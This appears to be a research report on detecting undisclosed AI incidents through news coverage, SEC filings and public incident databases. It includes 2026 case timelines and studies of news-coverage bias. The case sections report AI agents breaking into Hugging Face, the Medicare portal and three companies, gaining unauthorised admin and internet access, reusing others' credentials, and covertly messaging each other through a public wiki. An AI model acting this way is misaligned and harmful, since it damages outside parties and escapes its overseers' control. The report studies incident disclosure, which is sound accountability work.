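Many incidents probably appear in both the 307 and the 1,901 in *Whose Risks Count?*, because both studies used the AI Incident Database, but the smaller set is not a subset of the larger. The larger study also used two other databases, went back to 2016 and included foreign companies that file with the SEC. Its closest equivalent to 4 in 307 (1.3%) is 33 in 1,901 (1.7%). With only four cases, the smaller study has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 3.3%, so the two results are consistent.

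The few disclosures Chincholikar and Chawla found were mostly about events with large financial or legal consequences. Two involved reported losses of about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. An agent that enters another company's server and does little damage would be unlikely to appear in a filing on those grounds.

Only three of the seven incidents in the first two rows had a disclosure within six months. Extending the search from 12 months to 24 found no more disclosures, although some incidents were too recent for a full search. A search of securities filings that finds nothing is therefore worth repeating for at least a year.

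To check whether their search terms had missed any disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the 300 incidents without a specific disclosure. They found none, but a sample of 40 is too small to rule out a miss rate as high as 7.2%. At that rate, the search would have missed about 22 disclosures, three times as many as the seven it had found.

They also did not search press releases, company websites or blogs, so an incident that a company announced prominently on its own site would still count as missing if the company never mentioned it to the SEC. A ledger for AI developers therefore has to include more than securities filings.

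### Following up a candidate

When a search finds nothing, the affected party is often the best source of further evidence. The hospital may have server logs with the times and network addresses of the intrusion, which the developer could compare with its own records. An analyst should ask the hospital to exempt those logs from routine deletion and to say whether the developer has been in touch.

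The next step is to ask the developer specific questions:

- Was your system involved?
- When did you find out?
- Which authorities or affected parties have you told, and when?
- Have you published anything about it?

If the agent might still be active, the analyst should contact the developer immediately, because the developer may not know about the problem yet. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The analyst should record a refusal to comment as no answer, because companies refuse for many reasons.

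The analyst can then submit the case to the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository, both of which accept reports from the public. This preserves the sources and lets other people add to them. But the analyst should note who made the submission, or someone may later treat the database entry as independent confirmation of the analyst's finding.

### California's public reporting channel

Anyone can also report a critical safety incident to California under SB 53. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the form must ask for:

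- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's page about the law, links to an open portal where the public and developers can submit reports confidentially. The page doesn't list how many people have used the portal. The state's annual summary will cover reports from both groups.

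The second item on the form is the hardest for an outsider to answer. For example, showing that a model deceived its developer usually takes inside knowledge. Many candidates will not qualify. According to Pho, the state said that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

Reports from outsiders could still help California enforce SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will likely depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A carefully documented candidate would give the state something to investigate, though California is still working out how to handle such information. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

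### Developers' own duty to search the news

Under Measure 9.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, companies that sign the safety chapter commit to looking for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities. The measure doesn't specify how often they must search, in which languages or how thoroughly.

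A developer that did this well could find out whether its own agents were involved in an incident, which outsiders usually can't. In the earlier example of a flood of requests to a software registry, the developer could check whether its agents had contacted the registry that day. The news report could then lead to a disclosure without anyone having to name the developer publicly.

A signatory would also find it harder to explain why it had overlooked a widely reported incident. The Code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so an article that names no developer would not necessarily trigger them. But submitting a candidate to a public incident database puts it in a type of source that signatories have agreed to review.

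Better searches by developers would have mixed benefits for an outside detector. Signatories report to the AI Office, so these searches could increase the number of incidents that a regulator knows about but the public ledger lists as "not found". A company could also find the article, decide that the event was not a "serious incident" under the Act and report nothing. Independent monitoring would still be useful in those cases.

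### The harm from a false accusation

Treating every "not found" result as an undisclosed incident can easily lead to unfair accusations. Suppose 100 candidates are real incidents. Developers disclosed 80 of them publicly, reported 8 only to regulators in confidence and told nobody about the other 12. If the search finds 76 of the 80 public disclosures, 24 incidents remain. Accusing the developers of telling nobody would be wrong in half of these cases, because 4 were disclosed publicly and 8 were reported to regulators.

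A wrongly named developer could lose customers or face a pointless investigation, while the company responsible escapes attention. Other outlets may repeat the accusation, and the detector would count their articles as a new rise in coverage, which could be mistaken for confirmation. A developer that published a partial account and was then accused of hiding the rest might also regret publishing it, and would have less reason to answer the next enquiry.

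An accusation that a company has not published a document is easier to support if the company promised to publish it, because the document's absence from the public record is then itself the failure. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Few incidents are covered by a promise like this.

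Allmendinger and colleagues attached a supporting quotation to each label, removed the names of private individuals and provided a contact for corrections, all precautions that a detector could copy. They also warn that incident databases contain allegations as well as established facts, and that a missing disclosure does not show that a company broke the law.

An analyst who publishes a finding should name a developer only if there is evidence that its system was involved, and should describe the search precisely. In the hospital example, a fair statement would be: "As of 20 May, we had found no public statement from the company about the shutdown. It did not answer questions we sent on 14 May, and we do not know whether it has told a regulator." If the company later points to a disclosure the analyst missed, the analyst should correct the statement wherever it appeared and add the disclosure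 to the ledger under its original date.

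## Testing the method on the incidents of 2026

News monitoring can detect an incident before the developer discloses it only if someone else reports it publicly first. The possible lead time is the time between that first report and the developer's public disclosure, which is the most a perfect detector could have gained. The table gives the possible lead time for six cases from 2026 and, for comparison, a driverless-car crash from 2023.

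| Case | Event | Developer noticed | First public report | Developer's public disclosure | Who brought it to light | Possible lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | 21 July | Hugging Face | 5 days |
| Wiki episode (OpenAI) | About two months, including June | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | 5 September | Outside researchers and a news agency | 1 day |
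| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 23 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | Less than a day |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | Late July | 18 September | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* | Less than a day |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | By early October | By 9 October | By 9 October | Anthropic | None |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | By 9 October | By 9 October | Anthropic | None |
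| San Francisco crash (Cruise) | 2 October 2023 | By the next morning | 2–3 October (collision) | 24 October (dragging) | Press (collision); state regulator (omission) | About three weeks, for the dragging |

Only two of the six cases from 2026 had a possible lead time of a day or more. In the other four, the developer confirmed the incident on the day it became public or announced it first.

### How OpenAI learned that it had attacked Hugging Face

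Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing compromised production systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and published an account on 16 July. The company blamed an "autonomous AI agent system" but did not know whose it was. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

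According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first.

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and they contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with an attack on its systems, and its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

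*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) concluded that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face went public. So OpenAI was unaware of its role for most of the five days of possible lead time. It disclosed the incident within about a day of making the connection.

Some published dates conflict. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's customer enquiry on 16 July, and Forlini writes that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. Both relied on accounts of a talk that OpenAI gave on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report, which is later and more detailed.

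OpenAI also had warnings before the breach:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

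The public learned of these events at Black Hat, ten weeks after the first one. They were uninstructed actions during training and testing, so they count as undisclosed incidents in their own right. No news query could have found them while only OpenAI knew about them.

The technical report also describes agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July breach. An analyst should record it separately because the period is different, even though the victim is the same.

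### What a search would have shown from 16 to 21 July

Nobody seems to have published daily article counts for these six days, so any reconstruction has to rely on the dates and wording of individual articles.

A query naming OpenAI would probably have shown nothing unusual until 21 July, because the early coverage followed a post in which Hugging Face named no culprit. A long article might still have mentioned OpenAI or Anthropic, because Hugging Face had complained that the safety filters on leading AI models blocked its analysis of the attack. The broad query suggested earlier could have picked up such an article, but the narrow one, which requires three mentions of OpenAI, probably would not have. On 21 July, the number of articles matching each query would have risen sharply in response to OpenAI's own announcement, leaving no lead time.

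A query that named no developer had a better chance. These are some of the dated reports that it could have found:

| Date | Report |
|---|---|
| Sunday 19 July | ThreatCluster, a website that groups security news, first lists the story at 08:42 UTC |
| Sunday 19 July | An industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance, issues guidance |
| Monday 20 July | Axios, Security Affairs and SecurityBrief UK cover the breach |
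| Tuesday 21 July | Thailand's cybersecurity agency, ThaiCERT, issues a notice that attributes the attack to an automated AI agent |

However, the query suggested earlier might well have missed them. It requires an AI agent or bots, a word for an intrusion, and one of the words "registry", "server", "database" or "portal". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) opens with an AI agent, an intrusion and "internal databases", but an exact search for "database" would not match the plural. None of the four words appears in the openings of Mitchell's *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (2026), Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face's Autonomous AI Agent Breach* (2026) or ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). They describe the target as "infrastructure"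 or "datasets". The query would have found these reports only if one of its four words appeared later in the text.

Adding "infrastructure" and "datasets" would fix this, but an analyst would have had to think of those words before the attack.

Even a query with the right words might not have raised an alarm. ThreatCluster listed 25 sources for the story by 21 July, probably only part of the worldwide coverage. In the earlier example series, an average Sunday has 20 articles and a limit of 66, and an average weekday has 48 and a limit of about 94. If all 25 sources had published on the Sunday, the count would have been 45. If they had all published on the Monday, it would have been 73, so both counts would have been below the limit. On a panel of specialist security outlets where the query normally finds one or two articles a day, 25 articles would have stood out clearly.

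Some of those 25 may also have been copies. Mitchell's article appeared on SecurityBrief UK on 20 July and on a sister site, IT Brief Australia, the next day. Counting both would have added an article to the total for 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward.

Judging by these dates, a spike detector might have raised an alarm on 19 or 20 July, giving a lead time of one or two days instead of five. The alarm would have alerted an analyst to a possible incident without identifying the developer involved. The obvious next step would have been to ask every large developer whether its agents had been in contact with Hugging Face that week. OpenAI knew about the attack by 17 July, but it was asking whether it had been a victim itself. A direct question about its own agents might have prompted it to search its records sooner.

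Anyone who read Hugging Face's post on 16 July could have asked that question without a detector. When a victim announces an event on its own website, subscribing to security notices is faster than waiting for article counts to rise.

OpenAI's public disclosure left unclear who else it had told. On 23 July, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, but the FBI declined to comment, so an analyst's entry for this would have remained "unknown".

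### Three months of silence about Medicare

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal took much longer to reach the news. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. All these dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, except the last:

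- **19 June:** An OpenAI agent breaches the portal between about 4 and 5 am. It was still 18 June in the United States, which may be why some accounts give that date.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Almost 36 hours later, the agency's cybersecurity staff find the email during a daily check.
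- **15 September:** They confirm that the vulnerability exists.
- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office hears of the breach, nine days after OpenAI's email.
- **23 September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public at the United Nations in New York, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported.

OpenAI had already published its own account when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared, while it was still 23 September in New York. The possible lead time was therefore less than a day, after 97 days in which the public did not know about the breach. The Australian government knew for the last 12 of those days, and its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the delay.

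Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion and learned of it only when OpenAI wrote to it, so there was no earlier news to detect. Hugging Face, by contrast, discovered its attacker within days and disclosed the attack publicly.

According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it searched for more victims after the Hugging Face incident. In mid-August, that review found activity affecting four Australian government websites. Hugging Face's decision to publish may therefore have helped reveal the Medicare breach two months later. Neither case's lead time includes this benefit of outside reporting.

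OpenAI's public account of the breach also changed over the following days. Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown noted that OpenAI's first public account did not confirm this, although the company's email to Services Australia had mentioned creating a small test file. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, publicly confirmed that the agent had written files. The possible lead time for that detail was five days.

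OpenAI also changed its account of whether the model had accessed credentials. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of such access, but the public statement quoted by Gibson listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An analyst who had recorded only "disclosed" on 23 September would have missed both changes.

### The Gemini hacks and a missed clue

Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies in May, while an outside company, Irregular, was testing its hacking abilities. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, the day *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

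Coverage of Google would have spiked after the *Journal*'s story, when Google had already commented, so counting articles would have added nothing.

An analyst who read the earlier news closely could have done better. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) noted that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular. Meta had discussed its own in August. Once several of Irregular's clients had reported the same problem, an analyst could reasonably have asked the other large developers whether it had affected them. Asking Google on 31 August would have been 18 days before Google disclosed its incident.

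Google might have declined to answer, but an alarm about one company is still more useful if the analyst also asks who else used the same contractor or software. No alarm threshold would have produced this lead, because the relevant articles were about Google's competitors.

### The wiki that anyone could read

In the wiki episode, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German-language programming site as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes an investigation by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. They found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months, and that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The site's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June.

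The evidence was public for at least two months before any article appeared, and much of it pointed towards the developer. Someone reading the wiki could have found it during that time, when there were no news articles for a program to count.

Reuters broke the story on Friday 4 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. Its statement did not include the date the company found out.

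The possible one-day lead time would have been hard to use. A detector that checks each day's total after midnight would have raised an alarm on Saturday, when OpenAI was about to respond or already had. An analyst who read Reuters on Friday would have learned of the story before the alarm.

Asking the company earlier might not have helped either. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

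OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning its models had failed to follow human intentions. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, reports that OpenAI admitted AI companies had no agreed way of reporting misalignment. So the same kind of behaviour could lead to a public announcement or to none, depending on which team handled it.

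Sources disagree about what OpenAI told the European Union. Nolan writes that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, without saying when. Euractiv wrote the same month that OpenAI had not reported it. Both could be right if OpenAI informed the Commission without filing a formal report of a serious incident, but the published accounts do not show whether it did. An analyst should record the disclosure to the regulator as disputed.

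### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

Anthropic was the first to disclose the visa applications and the false police tip. Hoefer dates the disclosure to October, and linked news stories about both cases had appeared by 9 October.

The recipients had evidence of both events from the start. The State Department had 20 incomplete forms and the police had a false tip, but neither had any reason to connect that evidence with an AI developer. Incomplete forms and false tips don't normally interest reporters, so a detector would have had no articles to count.

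The delay still mattered, because Anthropic might have been able to prevent the August applications if someone had recognised the May ones for what they were. For the police tip, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, so faster detection inside the company would have saved far more time than a faster announcement.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

An older case had a longer possible lead time but was harder to interpret. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

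The collision was in the news within hours, and Cruise talked about it publicly but left out the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise described the dragging publicly the same day. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that its report to the national road-safety regulator had also left it out.

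A spike detector would almost certainly have correctly flagged the crash. The analyst would then have looked for a disclosure, found Cruise's statement about the same car, victim and night, and probably closed the case by mistake.

To catch the omission, an analyst would have needed evidence of what happened after the first impact, from the victim, rescue workers or the full video. Analysts should therefore be wary of treating a company's prompt statement as complete when people who were present have not yet given their accounts. Only someone who kept investigating an incident the company appeared to have disclosed could have gained the three weeks of lead time.

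### How long each case spent in each state

The four states of an undisclosed incident depend on whether outsiders know of it, whether it has reached the news and whether the news names the developer. The six cases from 2026 moved through them as follows:

| Case | (a) Nobody outside knows | (b) A third party knows | (c) In the news, developer unnamed | (d) Developer named but silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
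| Hugging Face | 11 July until Hugging Face detected it that week | Until 16 July | 16–21 July | – |
| Wiki | Possibly, before June | June to 4 September | – | 4–5 September |
| Medicare | 19 June to 11 September | 11–23 September | – | Less than a day |
| Gemini | From May until Irregular or a victim noticed | Until 18 September | – | Less than a day |
| Visa applications | From May until Anthropic told the government | Until the announcement | – | – |
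| Police tip | July to early October | Until the announcement | – | – |

The dates for state (b) are approximate, because a third party may know only part of what happened. The wiki's moderators, for example, knew that something was flooding their site but may not have known that OpenAI was running it. The police received their tip in July but did not know where it came from, so the tip counts as state (a) until October.

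News monitoring works only during the periods shown in the last two columns, which were very short in these cases. Gemini's intrusions went at least 110 days without any public report, and Google then stayed silent for less than a day after being named. Even if an analyst had acted instantly on every alarm, the public would have learned of most of these incidents almost as late.

Of the six incidents, only the Hugging Face breach reached state (c), because the victim could tell that an AI agent was responsible and was willing to say so. In the RubyGems episode, researchers named OpenAI before it had acknowledged anything. As in the wiki case, outsiders had already identified the developer by the time there was any news coverage to count.

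### What a sample of known cases can measure

These six cases give a rough idea of lead time, but not of recall, because all of them became public. Suppose a detector had raised a useful alarm on two of the six. Its recall on this sample would be a third, but if it had also missed another 54 incidents that nobody ever reported, its recall over all 60 would be about 3%. The sample doesn't show how many incidents went unreported.

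Lead time is also uncertain because it can only be calculated once a developer discloses the incident. Incidents that the press reports but the developer never acknowledges, such as OpenAI's alleged attempt to exploit a flaw through RubyGems, have no final lead time. Leaving them out makes news monitoring look less useful than it is, since outsiders would otherwise wait longest to learn about them.

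The table also contains fewer than six independent cases. Three involve OpenAI, and one of those came to light through a review that followed another of the three. The Gemini hacks shared a cause with incidents at three other developers. After July, reporters were also looking for breakouts, so a similar event in 2025 might have received less coverage or none.

Hindsight also makes the queries look better. Anyone who knows that the Hugging Face stories used the word "infrastructure" can write a query that finds them, but coverage of the next incident may use different words. For example, the opening of *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) contains "portal" and "hacked", which are both in the query that names no developer. However, that query also requires the phrase "AI agent", and the opening uses "OpenAI agent" instead. A query adjusted to catch the July coverage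 would still have found this article only if the rest of its text matched.

A fairer test would set the queries and thresholds using only incidents that were public by the end of July, then run them unchanged on coverage from August to October, counting every false alarm as well as the hits. GDELT and Media Cloud hold the past counts it would need. This test could show whether the method works on new events that reach the news, but it would still give no information about incidents that never did.

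## Which incidents the news leaves out

Some AI incidents are far more likely to reach the news than others, often for reasons that have little to do with how much harm they did. The incidents a detector finds through news coverage may therefore not show which kinds of failure are most common. A random sample could show this even if it included only one incident in ten.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route from an event to an entry in a public incident database as a funnel with six filters:

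- **Detection:** the harm happens and somebody can notice it.
- **Attribution:** somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- **Recording:** somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- **Reporting:** somebody who has seen the record tells others about it.
- **Capture:** the database's editors or software find that account.
- **Scope:** the event meets the database's definition of an incident.

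The fourth filter, "disclosure and reporting", covers anyone who speaks up, such as a victim or a regulator, as well as the developer.

An incident has to pass all six filters, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's booking system, and a lender's AI model gives unfairly low credit scores to people from certain postcodes. For each incident, the table gives invented probabilities of passing each filter after passing the earlier ones.

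| Filter | Hospital shutdown | Biased credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recording | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Reporting | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Capture | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| All six | 41% | 0.12% |

The hospital shutdown is about 340 times as likely as the credit model to enter the database, although no single filter makes it more than seven times as likely to pass. If there were 10 incidents like the shutdown and 1,000 like the credit model, the database would contain about four of the first kind and one of the second, so someone who relied on it would think the first kind was more common.

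Whoever runs a detector controls only the last two filters, capture and scope. Making both perfect would raise the hospital's chance from 41% to 51% and the credit model's from 0.12% to 0.3%.

Mengesha and colleagues give similar examples. The news is likely to cover an incident that is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously about AI, and whose victims speak English and have the means to complain. One example is an American chatbot producing a shocking output that spreads on social media until the company responds. Bias cases that go through the courts have a moderate chance of coverage. A credit model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country has a low chance, because no victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the problem.

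The breakouts of 2026 were dramatic, new and obviously about AI once anyone knew what had happened, but several did not pass the first two filters. The Medicare breach failed at detection, and the false tip to Philadelphia's police failed at attribution. The press seems to be good at reporting breakouts once they have been detected and attributed to AI, but almost no help with those earlier steps.

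The way a monitor collects articles adds further bias. The OECD's monitor uses what the OECD calls reputable international news outlets, so it may miss a story that appears only in a small local paper. Keyword queries also miss more articles about some events than others. In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, keyword matching on English articles about disasters and attacks found 78% of the relevant articles on average, but only 27% for one event.

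### Four million poor responses

Self-harm cases involving chatbots show how few incidents can reach the news. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found only three individual US cases in the OECD's monitor after removing duplicates and composite entries. They also estimated how many conversations had gone badly that year.

OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to all US chatbot users, which they estimated at about 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

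They then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their figures were about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gave about 2.4 million poor responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

This is a rough estimate, since it extends one company's figures to all its competitors. The researchers allowed for a factor-of-two error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 to 8 million for 2025. Not all of the 4 million are missed AI incidents, because a poor response that hurt nobody is at most a hazard in the OECD's terms. The three cases in the news involved death or physical harm.

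The estimate shows that news coverage can't measure how common this behaviour is or whether it is improving. Poor responses fell from 60% of the relevant conversations in 2024 to about a third in 2025, but their number rose because many more people were using chatbots. Three cases in a year are too few to reveal either trend.

The AI Incident Database came closer to the real scale, but mostly by recording what a developer had said. Its matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all came from two composite entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

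### Disasters that other news crowded out

News omissions are easier to measure for natural disasters, because aid agencies and governments keep their own records. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg checked 5,212 disasters from 1968 to 2002 against the evening news on the main US television networks. The networks covered about 10% of them.

Whether a disaster gets covered may depend on what else is in the news. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting extensively and the storm not at all. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250.

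To test this across the whole sample, Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games were taking place and by how many minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. An extra 2.4 minutes on the top three items lowered the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points, and the Olympics lowered it by 5. These are large effects, since the average chance was only 10%.

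The design is persuasive because the timing of earthquakes and storms does not depend on the Olympics. Eisensee and Strömberg found no significant relationship between the amount of competing news and the number of people a disaster killed or affected, so the disasters the news left out were not simply the less serious ones.

Crowding out may be weaker for a detector that counts online articles, because websites, unlike broadcasts, have no fixed length. But newsrooms still have a limited number of reporters, so a breakout during an election or a war might get one short agency report instead of investigations by ten newsrooms. Dividing the article count by the day's total news would not restore the missing articles.

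The type of disaster mattered even more than its timing. A drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. A disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe.

Thiemo Fetzer and Prashant Garg found a related pattern in foreign coverage, in a study the University of Bonn (2026) announced in August. According to the University of Warwick, articles about a country rose by 7.4% after an earthquake but did not systematically increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. International coverage also rose sharply once more than about 20 people had died.

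The harm from a biased credit model builds up slowly, like a drought, and has no obvious first day. A spike detector can miss this kind of harm even when newspapers cover it. If they published two articles a day about the model for 100 days, the total would be 200, three times as many as for the hospital break-in in the earlier counting example. But two extra articles a day would never exceed the detector's limit, and after a few weeks they would be part of the baseline.

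### Deaths, wealth and trade

*Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* used newer data from more countries, matching 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020 to 27,441 articles in English, Spanish and French. The typical event had 13 articles in English and none in French, while the most heavily covered event had 2,405 in English alone.

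The number of deaths was one of the best predictors of coverage, but there were big exceptions. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines, which killed one person, received 2,617 articles in the three languages, while an earthquake in Turkey that killed 41 received 1,100.

Wealth also mattered. A disaster in Nigeria needed ten times as many deaths as one in Russia to get the same US coverage, and a terrorist attack needed 21 times as many. After accounting for national income, the researchers found no significant difference between Africa and Europe in US coverage of disasters, which suggests that the gap has more to do with wealth than with geography.

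In all three languages, news outlets also gave more coverage to terrorist attacks on their country's trading partners. In US coverage alone, the estimated effect of trade was larger than that of deaths, but too uncertain to be statistically significant.

The study covered six months at the start of the pandemic, which may not be typical. It probably also understates the bias against little-known attacks, because its list of attacks came from a database built from media sources and would omit any attack that no outlet reported.

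These results suggest that an AI failure at a hospital in Lagos would get less foreign coverage than a similar failure in London, even if it hurt more people. Many AI incidents also cause no deaths, and deaths are what most reliably attract coverage.

### Protests in police records and newspapers

Protests are a useful comparison because many are small and harm nobody, like many AI incidents. In *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, Oliver and Myers (1999) used police records to list 382 public events in Madison, Wisconsin, during 1994, including protests, ceremonies and parades. They then looked for each one in the city's two daily newspapers.

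| Kind of event | Number | Share in either newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 382 | 32% |
| Involved conflict | 52 | 52% |
| No conflict | 330 | 28% |
| Organiser from outside the area | 26 | 15% |
| Sponsored by a business association | 10 | 90% |
| Sponsored by a youth group or school | 23 | 4% |

Some of these groups are very small, and the events differed in other ways, such as size. But when Oliver and Myers analysed the factors together, they found that events got more coverage if they were larger, involved conflict, took place in a central location or had a business sponsor.

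Police records are incomplete too. Oliver's *News as Data, News as Action* (2014) describes a search of both sources for a single month, in which 63% of the events appeared only in the newspapers. The percentages in the table therefore apply only to the kinds of events the police recorded.

A constant bias would at least allow comparisons over time. If the news always reported 10% of incidents, a doubling of reported incidents would mean that actual incidents had doubled. Mengesha and colleagues rely partly on this reasoning when they argue that trends are more robust than totals, because stable biases cancel out.

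The protest studies suggest that the biases may not be stable. In Madison, newspapers showed fewer protests in 1996, when police records showed more. Oliver suspects that election news crowded out protest coverage. In *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events*, Oliver and Maney (2000) found that the papers covered protests less when the state legislature was in session, after accounting for the issues involved.

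*Images of Protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage by two newspapers and three television networks. The best predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and whether its issue was already getting media attention. According to Oliver, the share of protests that got any coverage fell greatly from 1982 to 1991, even among the largest.

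A year-on-year comparison of AI incidents in the news could mislead in the same way. The number of reported incidents might fall in an election year while the actual number rises.

### Which AI risks get attention

Incidents as a whole have kept a stable share of AI news, according to OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, but the mix of topics changes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports from the organisation's monitor into 14 themes, covering subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes have gained a larger share of the coverage over time, some have lost share, and others attract attention only intermittently.

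A theme's share of reports can fall because the total number of reports has grown, even if the problem is no smaller. The number of reports on a theme may also fall because journalists now regard the problem as old news. Finding out whether the problem has shrunk requires a record that doesn't come from the media.

Coverage also varies by country. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model identified 12,385 that described negative effects of AI and sorted those effects into seven categories. The table shows the three most common, as a share of each country's articles. An article can belong to several categories.

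| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

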